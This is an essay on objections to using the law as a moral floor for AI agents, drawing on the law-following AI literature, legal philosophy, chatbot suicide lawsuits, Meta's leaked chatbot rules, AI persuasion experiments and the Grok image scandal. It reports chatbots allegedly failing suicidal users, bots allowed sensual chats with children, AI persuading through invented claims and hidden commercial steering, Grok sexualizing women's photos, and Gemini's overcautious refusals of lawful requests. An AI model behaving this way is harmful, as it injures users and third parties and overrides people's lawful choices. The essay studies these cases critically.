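# Objections to using the law as the moral floor for AI behavior

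## What does it mean to make the law a moral floor for AI?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks on behalf of a person or organization, which lawyers call its principal. It can search the web, fill in forms, send messages, spend money and write software, often with little supervision. An agent that can do most of an office worker's computer tasks can also break the law in most of the ways that worker could at a computer, including through fraud, hacking and unlawful surveillance. Some legal scholars and AI researchers therefore propose that developers design agents to obey the law, even when their principals order them to break it.

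Making the law a moral floor means that the agent never does what the law forbids, though other standards, such as a developer's ethics policy, may require more. The law could instead be a ceiling, in which case neither the agent nor its developer may refuse a lawful request on moral grounds. Or it could be one input among several, either a weighty reason or good evidence about what is right, which other moral reasons can sometimes outweigh.

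Critics of using the law as a moral floor for AI argue that the law permits grave harms, that it lags behind technology, that lawmakers wrote it with humans and patchy policing in mind, and that it sometimes commands injustice. They disagree about whether the law demands too little of an AI or too much. The strength of each objection depends on exactly what defenders of the floor have proposed, which is rather less than the slogan "AI should follow the law" suggests.

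### One shopping order, several designs

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, describe a demonstration in which OpenAI's Operator agent looks up the ingredients for a recipe and adds them to an online grocery order. Imagine a less innocent version. A user asks an agent to buy the food for a dinner party, veal included, and adds some further instructions:

- Promise the courier a large tip so that the food comes quickly, then cut the tip to nothing after delivery. (Suppose that the app allows this and no law forbids it.)
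- Report the wine as missing, although it arrived, and collect a refund.
- Send twenty sandwiches to people sleeping in a park, where a city ordinance bans handing out food without a permit.

An intent-aligned agent does what its principal wants, so it does everything on the list. A law-aligned agent buys the food and cheats the courier, but it refuses to lie to the shop, because that is fraud, and refuses to send the sandwiches. A value-aligned agent follows moral standards beyond the law, which its developer usually chooses in practice. It would probably refuse to cheat the courier or the shop, and it might well send the sandwiches. But it might also refuse to buy the veal if its developer thinks veal is cruel, even though the user never agreed to that.

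In 2025, *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, added law-alignment to intent-alignment and value-alignment, which were already standard terms in AI safety research. The paper proposes law-alignment as a side constraint, under which the agent stays loyal to its principal in everything except lawbreaking.

The same order shows how the possible roles of the law differ. If the law is a floor, the agent can't lie to the shop or send the sandwiches, but the courier's tip depends on whatever further standard the maker adds. If the law is a ceiling, the agent must cheat the courier and buy the veal, because both are lawful. If the law is one input, the agent can count the ordinance as a serious reason against sending the sandwiches and send them anyway. If the law is both floor and ceiling, it is the whole of the agent's morality. The defenders of law-following AI don't claim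 this, though one of their arguments tends toward it.

### From the "ethical minimum" to law-following AI

The idea that law contains the least that morality demands is much older than AI. Legal writers usually trace the phrase "ethical minimum" to the jurist Georg Jellinek's *Die socialethische Bedeutung von Recht, Unrecht und Strafe* (The Social-Ethical Meaning of Law, Wrong and Punishment; Vienna, 1878). For Jellinek, the minimum was the part of morality that a society needs in order to survive. The phrase suggests that morality requires everything the law requires, and more. If that is true, an agent never does wrong by obeying the law, though it may still do wrong in ways the law permits.

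Isaac Asimov introduced the idea of building rules into machines with his fictional Three Laws of Robotics (1942), and legal scholars later applied it to self-driving cars and weapons. Much of that scholarship assumed that a programmer would have to code each legal rule in advance, which is unworkable for most of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because language models can read statutes and judgments as written. The agent they propose would look up the applicable law, reason about it, track changes and consult a human lawyer in hard cases.

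They contrast this agent with what they call an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and weighs legal penalties against the benefits of breaking the law. A henchman may still avoid most crimes, because getting caught would hurt the principal. In the shopping case, it files the false refund claim if the shop seldom checks and drops the idea if the shop always does. The law-following agent doesn't weigh the odds of getting caught. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the distinction from legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" cares only about what the courts will do to him, while H.L.A. Hart described people who take the rules themselves as a guide to conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI can accept a rule in Hart's sense. For their purposes, it's enough that the AI behaves like someone who does.

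An AI agent cannot currently break the law, because statutes bind persons and software isn't a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan remark that telling AIs to follow the law is, for now, a bit like telling cows to follow it. To close this gap, they propose making agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties without necessarily having any rights.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers can, without new legislation, train an AI system to follow the laws that would bind a human who did the same thing. The survey, whose seventeen authors from law, computer science and philosophy include O'Keefe, treats law-following agents as one part of a wider field that also borrows methods of legal interpretation and institutions such as the duties of a trustee. It describes legal alignment as a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient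 for safe and ethical AI.

### Why prefer the law to a developer's values?

An AI agent needs some constraint beyond loyalty to its principal, because some principals want to do harm. The obvious alternative to the law is a set of values that the developer writes, as the leading companies already do in their own rulebooks. In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss the law-following proposal, often critically. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report on the meeting in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* and give four reasons for preferring the law: its legitimacy, its agreed sources, the relative precision of its rules, and its procedures for settling disputes.

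Legitimacy is the strongest reason to use the law as the floor. Large models are trained by a small number of people whom nobody elected. In the United States, a bill must pass legislative chambers that answer to different electorates, and courts can strike down the resulting law. Kolt and colleagues add that the public can comment on draft regulations and sit on juries, whereas companies often choose a model's principles out of public view.

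Defenders of a legal floor cite Google's Gemini as evidence. In early 2024, users found that its image generator drew racially diverse people when asked for German soldiers of 1943, and that it refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races. Many people concluded that Google had built its employees' politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues think the worry was reasonable. They cite research finding that the political views chatbots express most resemble those of the centre left, and they note that critics further left also complain of bias.

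The Gemini incident is weaker evidence than it looks. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people, had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, and had ended up with a model far more cautious than it intended. O'Keefe and colleagues accept in a footnote that, on this account, Gemini also failed at intent-alignment, since it did not do what Google wanted. Moreover, the complaint was that Gemini overrode lawful requests, not that anyone broke the law, and a legal floor does not prevent that. The angry users wanted something closer to a ceiling on such interference. The incident does show that one company's choices reach far and that people outside the company have little say in them, and that part of the argument from legitimacy survives.

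That argument still has limits. Both groups of authors tie it to republics, or to democracies under the rule of law, so it offers little to someone deploying an agent in a dictatorship. It also covers only what legislators have decided, and no legislature debated the courier's tip. A developer who lets an agent cheat couriers because no law forbids it can't claim a democratic mandate.

A simpler argument for using the law is that its sources are agreed. Lawyers in one country largely agree on where to look for the law: the constitution, statutes, regulations and decided cases. Moral philosophers have no such list. But this agreement exists only within a legal system and doesn't settle which system to use. For an agent that works across borders, Kolt and colleagues list candidates that include the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are located, and where its developer, its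 user and the people its actions affect are based. The legal floor for the shopping agent could be different under each.

Defenders also say that legal rules are clearer than moral ones, even if they are often poorly drafted. A developer's rulebook may tell a model to uphold fairness and add a few short examples, while a legal rule comes with the decisions of courts that have applied it. The claim seems right for theft or forgery, but less obviously right for the large part of the law that depends on words like "reasonable", which readers have to interpret with ordinary moral judgment. Language models may interpret such words better than one would expect. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes a study of negligence in which models and human jurors both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness, although most legal scholars think cost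 and effectiveness should decide. Other tests found differences between models and people, which sometimes depended on the model.

Unlike ethics, the law also has courts that can settle disagreements about what it means. This helps an AI agent less than it helps a litigant, because the agent has to act before any judge has ruled. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict what a court would decide, and they acknowledge the difficulties. Some rules that bind the executive branch almost never come before a judge. The prediction also has to exclude outcomes the agent could get by bribing the judge or hiding evidence, since getting away with an action that way doesn't make it legal.

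### What the defenders concede

O'Keefe and colleagues write that law-following agents "would not be angels". Many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so, and some legal duties are immoral. They suggest that everyone can think of a tax-funded programme they believe it is wrong to support. They also do not want an agent to follow every law. They would put the central parts of criminal and constitutional law first, along with basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, because it matters far more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. They doubt that an agent should always hold back from an action that may turn out to be illegal, partly because the law is often uncertain and partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They also deny that the law should be the only constraint on an agent beyond loyalty, or that agents should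 do no moral reasoning of their own.

So pointing out that the law is an incomplete guide to morality does not refute the case for making it a moral floor. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say that nobody thinks the law is a complete guide, and that some value-alignment is probably desirable.

However, these concessions mean that somebody has to choose which laws an agent must follow and how strictly. If the developer chooses, the agent's behavior again depends on the developer's values, and the argument from legitimacy is much weaker. The argument is stronger if a legislature chooses. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose this for the federal government. Congress would fund AI agents on condition that they follow the law, specify what that means, and require the government to show that an agent meets this standard before using it.

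The defenders are most confident of their case in government. A human official who breaks the law risks prison, a lawsuit and disgrace, but an AI agent has no such fears. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine to prevent permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner is rude to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of them and forges a note from the prison doctor to make the pharmacy stop the doses. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages, as states commonly do for their officials.

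If an AI agent replaces the warden and runs the prison by sending orders to the staff, the prisoner suffers the same injury but has no one to sue. The statute allows suits only against a "person", which the agent isn't. The medical staff are not liable because the forged note deceived them. The state is immune from suit in the example, and since no official is liable, there is no debt for it to cover. An agent built to follow the law would not have forged the note.

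An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks to go along, and some of them may refuse, whereas loyal software would not. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan hold firmly that any AI agent used for the most coercive powers of government, which they list as surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and incarceration, must be law-following. They don't extend this to every government task (writing leaflets for national parks probably doesn't call for it), and they say they have no strong opinion on how to regulate agents that work for private people and companies, where the police and civil courts still do much of the enforcement. At the Cambridge workshop, few participants disputed that the threat of liability will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human officials.

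The grocery agent is therefore a borderline case for O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Kolt and colleagues' proposal clearly covers it, since their lower bound applies to AI systems in general, and their examples include an agent that builds a website and an assistant that handles its user's money. An objection about private agents can therefore apply to the broader proposal without applying to the narrower one.

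### Where the objections fall

The items in the shopping order cover the ways legality and morality can combine, assuming that feeding hungry people is right and cheating a courier is wrong.

| | Legal | Illegal |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Buying the food. Nobody objects. | Sending the sandwiches to the park. Objection: the floor is too high, or in the wrong place. |
| **Wrong** | Cutting the courier's tip after delivery. Objection: the floor is too low. | Claiming a refund for wine that arrived. The floor does its work. |

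Defenders of a legal floor admit that some AI behavior would be legal but wrong, but it is an open question how much. In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that law-following constraints would solve most of the problems that value-alignment is meant to solve, and that developers and users could then safely give their agents a greater variety of values. Critics can test this claim by examining how much of the serious harm an AI could do is legal. Harm may be legal because legislators never foresaw it, chose to protect the activity, or regulated single acts when the damage comes from millions of them. If much of the serious harm is legal, the claim is false. The floor would still be worth having, but other standards would have to address most of the problems.

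The illegal-but-right corner is more awkward for the idea of a floor, because nobody is supposed to have good reason to go beneath a floor. If the law really were Jellinek's minimum, this corner would be empty, but it contains at least two sorts of case. In the first, a person does good by breaking a rule, as with the sandwiches, or with a driver who speeds in a medical emergency. Kolt and colleagues use the speeding example to argue that lawmakers wrote many rules expecting only partial enforcement, so a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit could upset a practice that the public and its lawmakers quietly accept. In the second, the law commands a wrong, and refusing is illegal. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned AI clearly will not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. This is hard to reconcile with calling obedience to the law *necessary* for ethical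 AI, unless "law" there means law that has already passed some moral test.

A third family of objections is that people with power can change what is legal. A law-following agent will refuse a government's illegal order to open citizens' mail, but it will comply if the government first passes a statute permitting the practice, although the act is just as wrong. Kolt and colleagues count it as an advantage that the law updates "automatically" as legislatures enact and repeal, so that developers don't have to decide anew what their systems should respect, but bad changes are passed on in the same way. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once by reinterpreting a law, and they suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. Such a panel would guard against one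 eccentric ruling but offer much less protection against a government with the votes to rewrite the statute.

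## How much harm can an AI do without breaking any law?

An AI could do a good deal of harm without breaking the law, because many wrongs are legal. In most countries it is legal to lie to a friend, to leave a spouse who has fallen ill, or to mock a neighbor in mourning. These wrongs are old, and lawmakers have mostly chosen to tolerate them, so they are a separate problem from harms that the law misses because they are new.

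### Why the law leaves wrongs alone

The best-known argument about whether the law should enforce morality began in Britain in 1957, when a government committee led by John Wolfenden recommended that Parliament stop punishing men for consensual sex with other men in private. The committee thought that some private morality was not the law's business. Patrick Devlin, a judge, objected in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may use the criminal law to defend that morality, just as it does to defend itself against treason. H.L.A. Hart answered in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that nobody had shown that private acts between consenting adults endangered society. He also thought that other people's disgust was not enough to justify the misery punishment causes.

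Hart and Devlin agreed that the law should demand only a minimum, and for AI this matters more than their disagreement. Even Devlin, who wanted the law to enforce morality, thought it should tolerate as much freedom as society could survive and respect privacy where possible. In Devlin's view, the criminal law is a statement of what will happen to people who misbehave, and good citizens don't use it as their standard.

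Lawmakers leave some wrongs legal to protect liberty, but also because enforcement costs money and goes wrong. To punish people for breaking promises to their friends, the police would have to read private messages, and courts would sometimes convict the innocent. A government that could punish unkindness could use that power on anyone it disliked, since everyone is unkind sometimes.

The fear of abuse is especially strong where speech is concerned. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The main opinion acknowledged that nearly everyone would find such a lie contemptible, but protected it anyway, partly because a government that could punish this lie could list other subjects on which lying is a crime.

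### From "legal" to "all right for an AI"

These are all reasons for a state not to punish people. They don't show that the acts are harmless or right, so they don't show that a developer should build an AI that performs them.

Jeremy Waldron's article "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) explains how a person can have a right to do something and still be wrong to do it. Waldron's examples include a lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity, and someone who deliberately confuses a simple-minded voter to influence how they vote. Their right to do this means that other people ought not to stop them, but anyone may still say that they are behaving badly. Waldron thinks rights work this way because they protect choices, especially choices about what sort of life to lead. A right that covered only the good options wouldn't protect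 much of a choice.

Now suppose that an AI agent confuses the voter just as much as the human did. The developer can train the agent not to do this, without anyone having to read private letters or go to prison. It is also hard to see whose life the agent would be shaping by its choice. It might be shaping its own if AI systems have interests that matter morally, but the case for a legal floor doesn't rest on that. Most of the reasons that protect the human wrongdoer therefore don't apply to the agent.

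The weak step in this argument is the assumption that the reasons for restraint apply only to states. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), on which Hart drew heavily, treats public opinion, as well as the police, as a threat to freedom. A company whose model talks to hundreds of millions of people could put more pressure on them than any neighbor could. The argument is therefore strong about what an AI should do to people but much weaker about what it should let them do.

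### The bystander who could have called out

The common law, the judge-made law of England and countries that inherited its system, generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing Co.* (1898), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire remarked that the priest and the Levite in the Bible, who passed a wounded man on the road, would not have been liable for his suffering. The rule has exceptions. Parents must protect their children, people who cause a danger must usually help those caught in it, and someone who begins a rescue, or leads another person to count on one, may have to carry it out.

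Judges and scholars have given sensible reasons for not legally requiring bystanders to attempt a rescue. If fifty people on a beach watch a swimmer drown, a court can't easily say which of them should have gone in. Rescuers sometimes drown too. An order to act also takes away more freedom than an order to refrain. Some legislatures find these reasons unconvincing. France makes it a crime to withhold help that one could give without risk, and Vermont has a similar law with a fine of up to $100.

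Imagine an agent that pays a woman's bills. While checking an invoice for a holiday cabin, it finds a safety notice saying the cabin's heater leaks carbon monoxide. She plans to sleep there tonight. She asked the agent only to pay the invoice, but it could warn her in one sentence.

The reasons for the common-law rule on rescue don't apply here, because there is no crowd of other bystanders, the agent runs no risk, and it loses no freedom worth protecting. But an agent that consulted only that rule would still pay the invoice without saying anything.

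Defenders of law-following AI have a good answer to this version. Their agent is loyal as well as lawful, and the woman would obviously want to know. A human agent also has a legal duty to pass on facts that matter to the job, and a leaking heater arguably matters to a cabin booking. But suppose the notice concerns the cabin next door, where a family of strangers is staying. The woman has expressed no wish about them, and in most common-law jurisdictions neither she nor her agent has a legal duty to warn them. The agent can say nothing and still be perfectly loyal and lawful. Requiring it to warn the family takes a standard beyond the user's wishes and the law, even one as minimal as "warn people of mortal danger when doing so requires no sacrifice".

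People would soon ignore an agent that warned them of every remote danger, and an agent that searched their private messages for signs of danger would be spying on them. These are reasons to define a duty to warn carefully, but they don't justify silence about the heater.

### The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Courts are now dealing with a case that is related to the bystander case but much harder. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Fortune (2025) reported the lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of the user's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's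 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

In another case, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that brings many of these suits, alleges that ChatGPT told a user named Joshua that imminent plans for suicide would lead to police intervention. On the day of his death in August 2025, Joshua described such plans for hours. According to the suit, no system of human review existed, and nobody came. If these allegations are true, the no-duty rule may not help OpenAI much, because Joshua had reason to count on a rescue.

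The families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for any of these deaths, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California has consolidated many of the private cases into one proceeding, and that lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on October 14, 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that one of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

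An earlier case also leaves the question open. The mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, and Google. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. The main charge in the eight new suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. So even if the states win, the rulings may do more to settle what a company can tell its customers than what a chatbot can tell a teenager.

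Courts have therefore not yet decided whether the conduct in these cases was lawful, so critics of the legal floor can't cite the deaths as proof that an AI can help to kill someone without breaking the law. The kind of agent that Kolt and colleagues propose wouldn't have to wait for the verdicts. It would follow the rules that bind a human, and in California a person who deliberately encourages a suicide commits a felony.

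But the attorneys general also complain of models that flatter users, imitate human emotion and build dependency. A human friend who behaved like that would be a bad friend, but would usually break no law.

### What Meta's lawyers and ethicist approved

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides clear evidence that legal review can miss an obvious wrong. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed more than 200 pages of internal guidelines for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines, which allowed "sensual" chats with children.

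According to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write an article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it included a disclaimer that the claim was untrue. Yet the same rules prohibited Meta's assistant from encouraging users to break the law.

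Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that its enforcement had been inconsistent.

It isn't clear whether the flirting was illegal. Laws against grooming often depend on an adult's purpose, such as sexual gratification or arranging a meeting, and it's uncertain what would count as a chatbot's purpose. Kolt and colleagues concede that legal concepts like intent may not suit AI systems. A chatbot limited only by settled law would have kept flirting. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor whom Reuters interviewed, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and a company whose system produces it. She thought that the law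 had no answers yet, but that the moral difference was clear.

The episode is also a problem for people who would rather rely on developers' values, because an ethicist approved these rules along with the lawyers. It supports adding some standard beyond the law, but gives no reason to trust a company to write that standard in private.

### Persuasion

Most attempts to change someone's mind are legal, including many that use bad arguments and false claims. This matters more now that AI persuades better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how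 far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

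All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost, even after many of them returned for eight more hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a human. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At human speed, it made about 12.

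Hackenburg and colleagues found that those claims were about equally associated with persuasion whether or not they were accurate, and that people who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. An AI that invents statistics about immigration policy therefore loses almost no credibility with its audience, and in most democracies it would face no legal penalty. The case is like Waldron's example of the confused voter, except that the persuader is far more capable.

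In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

There are good reasons not to panic about these results. Persuading people to help children is not an injury, and a pound is a small amount to give. The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. They don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

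A chatbot can follow a common advertising rule and still steer what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without being told that a fifth of the catalog was marked as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61.2% did, and most didn't notice the steering. Hidden advertising may well be illegal, so a better example of lawful harm is the version with a "Sponsored" label, which advertising rules commonly require. Adding the label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

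### An AI's own conduct and its user's choices

The obvious remedy, for developers to hold their systems to a standard above the law, faces a serious objection. Adults are entitled to make choices that other people think wrong, such as gambling, having affairs, writing cruel novels, refusing medical treatment or campaigning for a party that an AI company's staff despise. Parliaments and courts fought for a long time over how many of these choices to leave alone. An AI that refuses to help with them, lectures its user or quietly gives worse service reintroduces, through a product, restrictions that legislators removed from the criminal code. Nobody voted for the AI's rules, and users can't appeal to a judge. The user may also know something that the model doesn't. For example, a woman who asks for help with a cruel letter may be writing to a man who beat her.

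The harm grows as more people rely on AI. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the investor Marc Andreessen's prediction that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world". If Andreessen is even partly right, a refusal by a few popular models would be more like a ban than a neighbor's disapproval.

I think much of this reply is correct, but it is about an AI that polices its users, so it doesn't apply to most of the cases above.

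A chatbot that flirts with a child, invents a statistic or stays silent about a leaking heater isn't respecting anybody's choice. The AI itself does these things to people, and a developer who forbids them doesn't take away any freedom that an adult user has reason to want. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe honesty as an uncontroversial trait that developers already train into their models.

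Some standards for an AI's own conduct, such as disclosing when it intends to persuade, even leave people freer to make up their own minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, by at least 2 points on each of the 60 British policy issues in the study.

The suicide cases are harder to classify. Refusing to encourage a suicide and urging the user to call a helpline both concern the AI's own conduct. Alerting the police against an adult's wishes is closer to policing, and a mistake could send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a short story. A developer could reasonably require every model to do the first two and allow the third only when the danger is grave and immediate, or the user is a child.

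The distinction is least helpful when a user orders the AI to wrong someone else, as when a campaign tells its agent to send accurate but confusing messages to thousands of elderly voters. The campaign makes the choice, but the agent writes and sends the messages. Under Waldron's argument, the campaign has a right not to be stopped, but that doesn't entitle it to help. If a human employee declined to write the messages, the campaign would have to find someone else. But if every capable agent came from three companies with the same policy, the campaign might have no alternative, and declining to help would be very close to stopping it.

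## What happens when AI changes faster than the law?

Some harms are legal only because a new technology has just made them possible, not because lawmakers chose to tolerate them. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the "pacing problem", in which a technology affects society before governments can protect people with laws. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no law specific to it when he wrote.

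An AI that follows only the law will do a new kind of harm on request until the law forbids it. Critics conclude that developers need some other standard in the meantime. Defenders of the law reply that existing law already covers most new conduct and that laws made in haste are often bad.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why it is hard to regulate a technology at the right time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can control a technology most easily when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the controls. By the time the harms are obvious, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

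The problem of law lagging behind technology is easy to overstate. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have controlled many environmental and safety risks well, though often late. For example, they started reducing car pollution only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Regulators could do this partly because new machines often do harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits a gas that chemists already understand. The article warns that late control counts as success only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible.

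Collingridge's worry that harms are hard to foresee while a technology is new applies to some uses of AI. In 2022, nobody knew what years of daily conversation with a chatbot would do to a lonely teenager. The worry hardly applies to fake nude photographs, because anyone could guess how they would harm the person shown.

### Three kinds of gap

*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) looks at technologies from railroads to in vitro fertilization and finds that they cause four kinds of legal problem. A technology may need a new law, it may be unclear how an old law applies, the old law may cover too much or too little, or the reason for the old law may have disappeared.

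An AI that looks up the law before acting may find no rule, a rule on the subject whose wording doesn't cover the new conduct, or a rule that the legislature has passed but that isn't yet in force. The law on sexual images of real people has had all three gaps.

### Fake sexual images, 2017 to 2025

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Since 2015 English law had made it a crime to disclose private sexual photographs in order to cause distress, but the statute excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. An AI that consulted the statute would have found that it didn't cover such fakes. Harassment law could apply to a person who kept posting fakes to torment someone, but it didn't obviously forbid making a single picture for a customer.

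In 1994, the UK Parliament extended the offense of making indecent photographs of children to include "pseudo-photographs", more than twenty years before anyone could make them with a chatbot.

For adults, new rules arrived slowly. The table counts years from December 2017 and shows what an AI could still have done in each place if it followed only the criminal law on sexual images there.

| In force | Where | New crime | Years since December 2017 | Still allowed |
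|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | England, United States | None specific to fakes of adults | 0 | Making and posting nude fakes, short of harassment and similar offenses |
| July 2019 | Virginia | Maliciously spreading nude fakes to harass, coerce or intimidate | 1.6 | Making them, or spreading them for another reason |
| January 2024 | England and Wales | Sharing an intimate fake without consent | 6.1 | Making one |
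| May 2025 | United States | Publishing a realistic sexual fake online without consent | 7.4 | Making one, or publishing fakes of people in underwear |
| February 2026 | England and Wales | Making or requesting an intimate fake without consent | 8.2 | Most edits that put someone in a bikini |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 was the first US federal law to make it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, although many states already had such laws. It gave platforms another year to set up a system for removing reported images within 48 hours. The wait is longer in Europe, where a 2024 European Union directive gives member states until June 2027 to make such conduct a crime, according to University of Oxford (2026) commentary.

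### Grok in January 2026

At the end of 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, posted many of the results publicly. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied images from December 25 to January 1 and found that just over half showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81% showed people who presented as women. Grok was still putting women, and in some cases girls, into bikinis on January 6, according to Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026).

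An AI that strictly followed English law would have refused many of these requests. Sharing a fake intimate image of an adult had been a crime for almost two years, "intimate" included images of people in underwear, and sexual images of children were illegal however they were made. The scandal therefore partly supports using the law as a floor.

But the same AI could have posted the bikini pictures. According to a New Statesman (2026) article, the sharing offense could cover the underwear images but not the bikini ones, unless the prompts produced a clearly sexual scene, though either kind might distress the woman pictured.

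The AI could also have made nude pictures without committing the offense of creating them, because that offense was not yet in force. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it a crime to create, or ask for, a realistic intimate image of an adult who hasn't consented. It received royal assent, the last step in becoming law, on June 19, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences*), but a minister still had to bring the relevant section into force. In July the Ministry of Justice promised to do so "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Intimate Image Abuse*, 2025). The justice minister Levitt later explained that the government uses this procedure to allow enough time to manage a new law's impacts (*Intimate Image Abuse*, 2026).

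After the scandal, Davies-Jones, another justice minister, told a parliamentary committee on January 15 that she had signed the necessary regulations that day (*Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, 2026). The offense took effect on February 6. The whole delay lasted 232 days, only 22 of them after she signed.

Defenders of law-following AI have a partial answer. Kolt and colleagues would hold an AI to the rules that bind a human who does the same thing. A human artist who gave a customer a fake nude would arguably be "sharing" it, and on that reading the AI had to refuse from January 2024. But the AI could go ahead if "sharing" is read more narrowly, so that sending a file back to the person who ordered it counts as part of making it.

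Developers could also deal with laws that aren't yet in force simply by having their models follow a statute from the day it passes. The legislature has already decided that the conduct is wrong, and the usual reasons for delay, such as preparing the police and the courts, don't apply to a chatbot. This wouldn't work for every statute. In 1928 Parliament passed an act to fix the date of Easter, and no government has ever brought it into force. But there is little risk in following a ban on fake nudes too early.

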